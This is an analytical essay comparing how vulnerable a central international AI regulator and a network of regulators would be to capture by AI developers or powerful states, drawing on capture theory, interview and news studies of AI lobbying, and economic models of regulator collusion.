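# Capture Risk in Centralized and Distributed International AI Oversight

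## What is regulatory capture, and how could AI be overseen internationally?

Regulatory capture occurs when an interested party repeatedly steers a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Governments could oversee advanced AI through a central international organization that holds most of the authority, or through a network of regulators with no single authority above them. It is not obvious which carries the greater risk of capture, since an interested party would have a single target in a central organization but many weak points to exploit in a network.

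The captor, or the party that gains influence over the regulator, could be a leading AI developer such as OpenAI or Google, or a powerful state such as the United States or China. Either would have much to gain from influencing a regulator that decided which models may be sold and how much testing they need first. But people use the word "capture" loosely. If it covered every decision that pleases a company, both central bodies and networks would count as captured, and there would be no way to compare them.

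### From a market for rules to a test

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although the phrase does not appear in it. Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries try to buy. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the state sells its power to coerce. Firms want to use that power to get subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices.

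Industry tends to have more influence over regulation than the public does because its gains are concentrated and the public's losses are spread thin. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million consumers to five firms. Each consumer loses $2, which is too little to justify reading about the rule, let alone campaigning against it. Each firm gains $20 million, which can pay for many lawyers. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

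Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s and found stricter limits where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most directly with trains. This suggests that the railroads had secured protection from competition. Carrigan and Coglianese offer a more innocent explanation that fits the same correlation. States with long hauls may have had fewer people spread over more land, so heavy trucks put fewer of them in danger.

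Later writers broadened the concept before anyone made it more precise. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the economic literature, covers revolving doors (staff moving between a regulator and the companies it regulates), lobbying with information, and coercive pressure. Its broad definition of capture, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is the process through which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This includes influence on legislatures as well as agencies, and influence that harms nobody. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* attributes to Dal Bó a narrower definition, in which regulated firms manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Neither definition provides a way to distinguish a captured decision from one that a company happens to like.

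Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out a three-part test for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges capture must first give a model of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that benchmark and towards the interested party. Finally, the accuser must show that the party deliberately pushed for the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

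The evidence for some famous cases of regulatory capture is weak. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railroad regulator in the United States, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it contains only a prediction from an interested observer and no evidence of what the commission did. Scholars also often cite the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite a historical study that found no sign of improper pressure by broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted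 that decision.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict test may miss real cases. The legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, by contrast, argues in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012) that when an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favor, observers should presume capture and let the agency defend its choices. Shapiro reasons that most protective laws aim for the greatest reasonable protection, while the companies can be relied on to want less.

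The two approaches lead to different accounts of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. Shapiro treats it as a clear case of capture. Moss and Carpenter cite more complicated findings by Christopher Carrigan that oil companies pressed the agency, but that voters and elected legislators also pushed it towards the industry, and that legislators had given it aims that may have been incompatible from the start.

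In international AI oversight, Shapiro's presumption is a good reason to investigate possible capture, but it isn't enough to establish it. Much of the pressure on an international body happens in private, so most of it would go uninvestigated if investigators first needed proof of intent. But the presumption alone would find capture even when a body agreed with a developer because the developer was right.

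### Strong and weak capture

A captured regulator may still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when regulation does less good than it should but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping the policy, or replacing both the policy and the agency.

Moss and Carpenter express the distinction as a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the minimum net benefit that justifies regulating. An uncaptured policy is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture becomes strong when B − K − C falls below η, or equivalently when C exceeds B − (η + K).

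If η is zero, a hypothetical testing rule for AI models with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 has a threshold of 60. If a developer's influence destroys 25 units of value, the public still comes out 35 ahead and the capture is weak. If it destroys 70 units, the public ends up 10 behind and the capture is strong. A worse-designed rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 95 has a threshold of only 5, so influence that destroys 10 units makes it harmful. The label therefore describes the damage to the public rather than the degree of influence over the regulator, and even mild pressure can lead to strong capture when a rule is badly designed.

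Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mostly from American agencies, and they attribute this rarity partly to press scrutiny, public comment procedures, and courts that can strike down decisions. An international AI body might have weaker versions of all three, so their conclusion may not apply to it.

Captors also differ in what they want. Stigler worried about incumbents who use regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common modern form is "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In AI, a leading developer might welcome a licensing system too expensive for small competitors, or it might prefer a brief test that its models are sure to pass. The two forms also need different remedies. Abolishing a regulator that protects incumbents ends that protection, but if companies have already weakened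 the regulator, abolishing it gives them more of what they wanted. In that case, Carpenter and Moss suggest, the answer may be to build a replacement.

### How influence travels

The most familiar channel of capture is material reward. A restaurant inspector who hopes to become a chain's head of hygiene has a reason to go easy on its kitchens, even if nobody mentions the job. Shapiro describes the same incentive among officials who expect to work for the companies they regulate, or who came from those companies and plan to return. Companies can also affect an agency's budget by influencing the legislators who fund it. Material incentives include threats as well. Carpenter and Moss describe models in which a well-meaning regulator backs down for fear of a lawsuit or political retaliation.

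Companies can also capture a regulator without offering any reward, by controlling the information it relies on. Regulators often have to take companies' word for things they cannot check themselves. This is known as information dependence, and Shapiro argues that it can lead even public-spirited officials to industry's preferred policies. An article in ProMarket uses the term "epistemological capture" for control over the wider supply of information. In AI, the dependence starts with access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill.

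However, a regulator's dependence on companies does not prove capture. Moss and Carpenter draw on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that an honest regulator in a complex industry may have to rely on companies for expertise, and that the results can look pro-industry. This may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. The problem arises when a company exploits this dependence, for instance by withholding test results that would change the regulator's mind.

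The third channel is a shared outlook. A school inspector who spent twenty years teaching classes of thirty-five may see that size as normal. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for the way regulators absorb an industry's view of the world until they sincerely believe that its agenda serves the public. The experts who advise them can absorb it too. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Luigi Zingales, who asked whether special interests had captured the academic economists on whom regulators rely for supposedly neutral advice. Cultural capture is the hardest kind to prove. Carpenter and Moss count it only where companies deliberately shaped opinion for their own benefit and the public lost by it, which excludes cases where a regulator and a developer reach the same view independently.

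### When the captor is a state

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture in terms of the regulated industry, but they allow that "interest" could replace "industry", and they give labor unions as an example. A powerful state fits this wider definition, though it exerts influence differently from a company. A company has no vote in an ordinary treaty organization, so it has to work from outside, through money, jobs, data and friendly governments. A member state votes, pays part of the budget, proposes people for posts in the secretariat (the organization's permanent staff), and can threaten to leave.

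Most of the pressure that governments put on international organizations is legitimate, which makes state capture harder to recognize. A government is engaging in ordinary diplomacy when it argues in open session that a reporting rule for AI developers is too expensive, wins some amendments, loses others, and votes. It would be evidence of capture if the same government repeatedly pressed the secretariat in private to delete unwelcome findings about its own companies' models, and withheld its contribution until the findings were removed. The benchmark in this case is the organization's duty to report accurately. The deletions show a shift away from that duty, and the withheld money shows the government's intent and action.

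The same distinction applies to company lobbying. A developer may well be right when it tells a regulator that the regulator's test measures the wrong thing, and the public gains if the regulator checks the claim and fixes the test. Lobbying becomes capture when it repeatedly moves decisions away from the public interest.

The benchmark is less reliable at the international level because no world electorate can say what the public wants. Shapiro cites a workable substitute from the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter, who compares an industry's influence with the balance of interests that a regulatory system's founders intended. For an international body, the founding agreement sets out that balance. The substitute fails if the captor helped write the agreement, because an agency that faithfully carried out a slanted mandate would not appear captured.

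In AI, capture by companies may also be hard to separate from capture by states. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, who served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and the few governments that host them. A host government may press an international body on behalf of its national champion, or use that company to press its own case.

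### From a central body to a network

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralization as the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. On this spectrum, they place trade towards the centralized end, under the World Trade Organization, and environmental policy much further towards the decentralized end, with hundreds of agreements and no authority to settle overlaps. Such fragmentation can have perverse results. For years, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

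Cihon and colleagues use two terms for distributed oversight. Fragmentation is a patchwork of organizations that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A regime complex is a network of at least three international regimes on a common issue, with overlapping members and interactions that may cause problems. They see a risk of capture in both centralized and distributed oversight. A single institution may make lobbying cheaper because lobbyists have only one place to go, while several parallel institutions may favor powerful actors, who can afford to send people to every meeting when smaller parties cannot.

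How centralized an oversight system is depends on the powers of its institutions as well as their number, because a single organization with no powers centralizes very little. Different institutions can also perform different functions. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models, ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions, and raises the possibility of a halfway design in which one organization steers the AI work of many others. The benefit of capturing a body depends on its function, since a captor could gain control of the official description of a risk from a scientific body or permission to go ahead from an enforcement body.

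The bodies that exist in December 2026 occupy quite different positions:

- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July, are central in reach but weak in authority, and Stokel-Walker reports that the first review that could strengthen them will come in 2027 or 2028.
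- The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is a single intergovernmental organization, but how central it becomes will depend on which states join and what they let it do.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a central regulator for one region, where it supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 and the AI Security Institute (2026) still uses, stands nearest the network end: its ten members, nine countries and the EU, compare methods for testing models under British coordination, with no regulator above them.

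## How much influence do AI developers already have over their regulators?

AI developers have frequent contact with the people who write AI rules, and they influence which problems those people think about. There is much less evidence that this influence has led to regulatory capture. Researchers have looked for capture by interviewing policy experts, analyzing news reports, and examining the comments that companies and others send to American agencies.

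### What policy experts report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) relied on interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, mainly about American policy on general-purpose AI, with a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of these organizations were in the EU or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

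The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Wei and colleagues then counted how many interviews treated each channel as important:

| Channel | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies argue that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet legislators in private or at dinners | 13 |
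| Academic capture | Companies fund university labs and supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Developers withhold details of their training data | 9 |
| Status | Legislators want to be close to famous technology executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for sponsored articles | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Investors fund candidates who oppose AI regulation | 4 |

Developers can influence regulation through agenda-setting before anyone drafts a rule. If they persuade officials to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, instead of the underlying models, most of the burden falls on their customers. Developers can also publish their own safety policies, which officials may then treat as the natural starting point for regulation. Some interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments companies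 made to the White House in 2023 had this effect, although Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial.

The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft, later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Others did not think such moves were a major problem yet, but some expected more of them once AI rules took effect and people who understood the rules became valuable to companies.

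Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all, the form of capture that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. One of them said that developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not succeeded commercially, a reason that weakens as their revenues grow.

Most interviewees did not believe that AI companies had already captured American policy. Interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. This range makes it harder to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which starts from a defensible account of the public interest.

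The interview counts record opinions. Experts raised agenda-setting in 15 interviews, which shows that they worry about it but not that it changed any rules. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers' list may have prompted some of the answers. When the interviews took place, nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviewees mostly described influence over legislators and could say little about how companies treat a working regulator.

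The numbers on lobbying are firmer. Cheng and Tanglis, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. These figures measure companies' lobbying effort but don't show how much it influenced regulators.

### What news reports show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of industry influence. The team first developed a list of 27 mechanisms from a literature review and ten months of weekly expert meetings. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest such as the revolving door, pressure on other companies, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two team members read each article and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five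 articles came from a collection that experts had put together. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations, between October 2023 and March 2025.

The team recorded 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, which includes exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks, and evasion of the law. They found a company disregarding existing law in 17% of the articles and one relying on a contentious interpretation of it in 14%. The laws covered antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor.

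The team also found that 49 articles contained narratives justifying industry's position. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%), appeals to the national interest, and concern about competitiveness (12%). Governments made some of these arguments themselves. Eight articles included both a government adopting industry's framing and the argument about competitiveness.

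Another 7% of articles contained the complaint that AI rules are unclear or differ too much between places. This matters for the choice between central and distributed oversight, since a global company has a reason to prefer one set of rules. But the complaint may also be correct, and an official with no ties to industry could make it.

The totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that experts collected but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% of the experts' articles and 5% of the Reuters reports. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their answers, the two readers of each article marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on.

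A larger problem is that many of these mechanisms can operate without capture. A company that breaks copyright law defies the authorities but has not necessarily influenced them. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation. Yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than a count of press reports can support.

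### What companies tell agencies in writing

American agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments before finalizing a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, then used language models to help extract and classify the sources that commenters cited.

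The results do not fit Wagner's theory well. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organizations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and more than three times as many legal ones. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and associations making the legal arguments.

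Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no such pattern. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses, although the paper's discussion section states that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, which had not been peer reviewed and made up 64.1% of their self-citations.

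This is good evidence that AI companies are not overwhelming agencies with citations. It is weaker evidence about information dependence, because the facts a regulator most needs from a developer, such as unpublished test results, would not appear as citations. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the comments affected any rules, because many of the proposals had not yet led to regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

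### Why AI may be unusually exposed

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety regulation has enormous potential for capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, Metcalf attributes this to rapid innovation, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

AI changes so quickly that regulators' knowledge goes out of date. An elevator inspector can still use most of what they learned ten years ago, but an official who has spent a year learning to test one generation of AI models may need the developers' help to understand the next. Regulators also struggle to recruit AI specialists, partly because industry pays more. Higher salaries would help, but even expert staff would not necessarily know how companies adjust their models after release or weigh safety against cost.

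The concentration of resources in a few large firms adds to the advantage Stigler described, because they can agree on a common position more easily than thousands of small firms could. These firms also control much of the computing power that academics need to study large models. Academics whom a regulator consults for independent advice may therefore depend on the same firms.

*Law Proofing the Future* uses California's 2018 privacy law to illustrate the danger. Legislators hurried because a wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative that could have imposed stricter rules. They relied partly on wording and advice from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the law. Large companies could also absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Yet the law gave users significant new rights, so if this was capture, it was probably weak capture in Carpenter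 and Moss's sense.

This kind of exposure does not make capture inevitable. Drug companies also know more about their products than regulators do, but regulators can refuse to approve a drug until they see the trial results. An AI regulator's exposure would similarly depend on what it could require developers to disclose.

### Useful advice and convenient accusations

Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise. Even *Law Proofing the Future*, which opposes most new laws aimed at AI, does not recommend shunning industry's advice. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about a congressional hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. The former officials provided "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited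 the company. Legislators need their own expertise to distinguish the two.

Not every AI safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, as Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out during the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Some people use "capture" as a label for rules they dislike. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory of regulation. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans brought them customers. Similarly, sincere campaigners for AI safety could be helping companies that would profit from the rules.

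Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, and warn that such accusations can be premature or counterproductive. They cite L. Adler's finding that talk of regulatory capture helped legitimize the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. Critics of technology companies can also use the term too broadly. Birhane and colleagues list "hyping technologies" as a mechanism of capture, although a company can exaggerate what its product does without affecting any rule.

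### From national to international oversight

Almost all of this evidence concerns national or EU policy. Tran and colleagues studied only comments to American agencies, while Birhane and colleagues searched for news about policy in the United States, Britain and the EU. Wei and colleagues warn that capture may take very different forms in international institutions. None of the three studies compares a central regulator with a network of regulators, or examines whether a powerful state could capture an international body. Birhane and colleagues do examine governments, but mainly as accomplices of the companies.

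No interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies were trying to capture regulators through the structure of oversight, for example by keeping rules uneven so they could choose the most lenient regulator. But there were few AI regulators to choose between in early 2024, so companies had little reason to try.

A company that relies on private meetings has to arrange more of them for each new regulator, but it can use the same argument about losing an AI race with all of them at little extra cost. If such agenda-setting matters as much as the interviewees believed, adding regulators may not make influence much more expensive.

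## Is one regulator cheaper to capture than many?

Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body offers "a single locus of influence," which is a reason to prefer several bodies. But they also warn that parallel bodies favor whoever can attend them all, which is a reason to prefer one. They mention undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. This example shows that a central body is vulnerable, but not that several smaller bodies would have been harder to influence.

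### The cost of influence and the size of the prize

Suppose it costs €0.2 million a year to attend a forum where officials discuss AI rules. A campaign group with €0.4 million can attend two forums out of ten. A developer with €10 million can attend all ten for €2 million and have €8 million left for lawyers and research. In eight of the forums, officials hear from the developer but not the group. If governments merged the ten forums into one, officials would hear from both.

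The developer would still heavily outspend the group. At the single forum, the group would have €0.4 million against the developer's €10 million, a ratio of 1 to 25. If the developer spread its money evenly over ten forums, the ratio would be only 1 to 5 in the two that the group attends. But attendance probably matters more than the ratio, because one well-informed objection can make an official check a developer's claim. Five such groups could also cover all ten forums by taking two each, if they trusted each other to speak for them.

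The same applies to governments. A country with two AI specialists in its foreign ministry cannot follow ten negotiations, while the United States or China can staff all of them.

Cihon and colleagues point out that when oversight is fragmented, each organization has to hire its own machine learning experts, who are in short supply. If 100 experts were willing to work in oversight, a central body could employ all of them, while ten regulators would have ten each. The smaller teams would probably depend more on developers for information, so developers could influence them more easily without spending more.

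On the other hand, a central body is a more valuable target. Suppose a lenient decision is worth €100 million to a developer if it applies worldwide, or €10 million in each of ten equal markets. If influencing the central body costs €20 million and influencing each national regulator costs €3 million, the central body is cheaper to capture than all ten national regulators, which would cost €30 million together. But the developer profits either way. To deter it, the cost of influence would have to exceed €10 million for each national regulator and €100 million for the central body. In this example, the central body has to be ten times as hard to influence as a national regulator to be equally safe.

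A single regulator might be harder to capture. Rival developers, foreign governments and campaigners who would ignore a decision in one small market have a reason to contest one that applies everywhere. However, they don't necessarily represent the public. Developers who compete fiercely for customers may all want the same easy test, and then the higher stakes bring more money to the same side.

A captured central body can also do more damage. Cihon and colleagues warn that the qualities that make such a body powerful may worsen the effects of capture, and that giving one body responsibility for many issues makes any failure more severe. A central body could therefore be the greater risk even if it were harder to capture.

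### Why rivalry can make silence harder to sell

So far, the cost of capturing one regulator has not depended on what the others did. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that it can. When a government divides monitoring among several regulators, each may find it harder to make a corrupt deal with the company. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, explains how this works with a related model developed with Mathieu Meleu.

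In the model, a government buys a service from a monopoly, and only the monopoly knows whether its costs are high or low. If they are low, it can pretend they are high and collect a larger payment. Economists call this extra profit an information rent. The government sends a regulator, who either finds proof that costs are low or finds nothing. A regulator with proof can report it, which ends the rent, or offer to hide it for a share of the rent.

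An AI regulator could face the same temptation if it found a dangerous flaw in a model shortly before release. Suppose hiding the flaw is worth €10 million to the developer. Secret payments are inefficient because a promised job, for example, may cost the developer more than it is worth to the regulator. If each euro the developer spends is worth 50 cents to the regulator, the developer can offer a bribe worth at most €5 million to the regulator. The government can keep the regulator honest by offering a €5 million reward for reporting the flaw.

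Now suppose two independent tests each have a 60% chance of finding the flaw. A single regulator that runs both will find it 84% of the time, so the government pays an average of €4.2 million in rewards per flawed model.

When each test has a separate regulator, neither regulator knows what the other has found. A regulator that finds the flaw knows there is a 60% chance that the other has found it too and will report it, which would make its own silence worthless. Silence has value only in the remaining 40% of cases, so it is worth €2 million on average instead of €5 million. The government can match that average by paying €5 million to a regulator that reports alone and nothing when both report.

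| Test results | Probability | Reward with one regulator | Total reward with two separate regulators | Total reward with two that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests find the flaw | 36% | €5 million | €0 | €5 million |
| Only one finds it | 48% | €5 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| Neither finds it | 16% | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Average | | €4.2 million | €2.4 million | €4.2 million |

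The average saving is €1.8 million, which is the 36% chance that both regulators find the flaw multiplied by the €5 million value of silence. The government would save nothing if the regulators examined different models, or looked for different dangers in the same model, because they would never find the same flaw. Having several institutes test the same model might therefore create this kind of rivalry, but dividing the world's AI models among ten regulators would not.

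The result also requires the regulators not to coordinate. If they compare findings before deciding what to report, they can sell their silence together, and the saving disappears (last column of the table). Laffont calls the assumption that regulators will not collude the major weakness of this kind of argument. The assumption fits AI institutes poorly, because they have good reasons to share what they learn.

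A powerful state could undermine the rivalry without any deal between the regulators. Suppose the developer's home government runs one of the two institutes and orders it to stay silent. The other institute is then the only one that might reveal the flaw, so its silence is again worth the full €5 million.

The model is even harder to apply to an international network because it includes a government that can reward honest regulators, and a network has no such authority above its members. Reputation might partly replace these rewards, since an institute looks incompetent if it misses a flaw that another institute publishes. The model also assumes that regulators find evidence for themselves. If they rely on test results that the developer has selected, the developer may not need to buy their silence.

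Even where the assumptions hold, the saving must be weighed against the cost of a second regulator. If only one model in five had a flaw like this, the saving would average €360,000 per model tested. Laffont also cites an argument that specialized regulators may be easier to collude with, which would reduce the saving further.

Some economists have reached the opposite conclusion about corruption. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) cites a 1993 model by Shleifer and Vishny as showing that several officials who set their bribes independently will demand too much in total. Hiriart and colleagues object that this model treats the amount at stake as fixed and ignores how a government could respond. The model also describes a different problem from capture, because a company that has to bribe ten officials for permits it deserves is mostly a victim of extortion.

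Hiriart and colleagues suggest another way to separate regulators, with one body inspecting a company before an accident and another investigating afterwards. The company and the inspector then have to worry that the investigator will discover both the safety failure and any deal between them. Canada made a similar change in aviation. Its Department of Transport had set safety standards, licensed airlines, run airports and investigated accidents, until concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board to investigate accidents. This reform needed only two bodies in one country, and a central AI organization could also leave accident investigations to a separate body.

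Some evidence suggests that companies lose from separation. In *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, Marín Uribe and Sicotte (2003) studied how investors reacted when the United States divided its maritime agency in two. They found strong evidence that investors expected the split to hurt ocean shipping companies, and some evidence that it helped industries that exported more than they imported. This fits Laffont and Martimort's theory, but the shipping companies may instead have suffered because the split gave the job of promoting shipping to a separate agency, so their regulator no longer had a duty to help them.

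*Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency* (Hemsley, 2016) concludes that separating corruptible regulators is best when the projects they regulate are large. If the same holds for AI, separation would be most useful for the decisions worth most to developers.

### Is influence cheaper on a smaller scale?

In Federalist No. 10, published in 1787 to win support for the American constitution, James Madison argued that a faction can more easily dominate a small society than a large one, where it has to compete with many other interests. The common belief that local governments are easier to capture than national ones goes back to the *Federalist Papers*, according to Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, which uses a model of elections to examine when the belief is true.

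In their model, two parties compete for the votes of rich, middle-income and poor citizens. Informed voters respond partly to the parties' policies, while uninformed voters respond to campaign advertising. Some of the rich fund a lobby that pays for this advertising in return for favorable policies. As a result, the parties give each class a different weight when choosing policy. A poor citizen's weight is α<sub>p</sub>, the share of the poor who are informed. A rich citizen's weight is α<sub>r</sub> + ℓχG, where α<sub>r</sub> is the informed share of the rich, ℓ is the share of the rich who fund the lobby, χ is the power of campaign money to win votes, and G is the party's chance of winning.

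For example, suppose a town has two poor citizens for every rich one and no middle class. Half of the poor and 80% of the rich are informed, so 40% of voters are uninformed. Assume that χ equals that share, half of the rich fund the lobby, and each party has an even chance of winning. A rich citizen then has a weight of 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a poor citizen. Now suppose that in national politics, better news coverage informs 80% of the poor as well, which lowers χ to 0.2, and only a quarter of the rich fund the lobby because they are harder to organize. The weights become 0.825 for a rich citizen and 0.8 for a poor one, so most of the advantage of being rich disappears.

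This supports Madison, but other parts of the model suggest the opposite. Local elections may be less predictable, which gives a lobby less reason to invest in the party that usually wins. A national party can also move its money to the districts where it will sway the most uninformed voters, so lobbying may buy more influence nationally. Bardhan and Mookherjee find that if each extra euro spent in a district wins fewer votes than the last, decentralization increases capture in the most unequal districts and reduces it in the more equal ones. They conclude that only evidence from particular cases can settle which level is more vulnerable.

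The evidence cited by Bardhan and Mookherjee and by Laffont gives Madison's argument mixed support at best. Bardhan and Mookherjee mention a study of a school program in Bangladesh, which found that benefits missed the intended recipients less often when decisions were local. Laffont notes that Gilbert and Kahn suggest industry captured regulation in the United States more when it moved from local franchising to state agencies.

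Nobody elects an international AI regulator, so the model does not apply directly. But the two conditions that favor Madison's view, better-informed citizens and interest groups that are less united, may still matter. A central body would probably get more press coverage than the tenth national regulator to consider the same question, which would help the public follow its decisions.

It is less clear that developers would be harder to organize globally. Farmers or shopkeepers become more numerous and varied as a jurisdiction grows, but the leading AI developers are the same few companies everywhere. They could form a united lobby at a global body almost as easily as in one capital. A country's single national champion, by contrast, may face no rival at home but would have to compete with American and Chinese developers at a global body. Madison's argument therefore applies better to capture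 by a national champion than to capture by an alliance of all the leading developers.

### Networks and markets of AI regulators

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues prefer a network to a central body in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025). They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. They argue that overlapping institutions would similarly protect AI governance from delays and failures at any single point, and would let governments try different approaches.

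Redundancy works best when failures are visible. Other regulators can take over from one that has run out of money or missed a deadline. But a captured regulator may go on publishing reports and approving models as usual, so the others have no obvious reason to step in. Having several regulators also lets developers take a model to a more lenient one. The Brookings argument is therefore more convincing about resilience than about preventing capture, unless the regulators regularly check each other's work.

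Another proposal is a regulatory market, in which governments license private regulators and AI companies have to hire one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers who accept oversight from a private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball considers a central government regulator a poor choice for practical and political reasons, and thinks it essential to authorize several competing bodies.

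Competition among regulators may not prevent capture, because a developer that can choose its regulator only has to influence the one it hires, not all of them. The others may become more lenient to win its business. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, and whether competition reduces capture depends largely on how well they work.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the incentives in a regulatory market. Private regulators decide whether to invest in good tests, and companies see that choice before deciding how safely to develop their models. Good tests cost money, so without government payments regulators choose poor ones. A flat payment does not help if the government cannot tell good regulators from bad.

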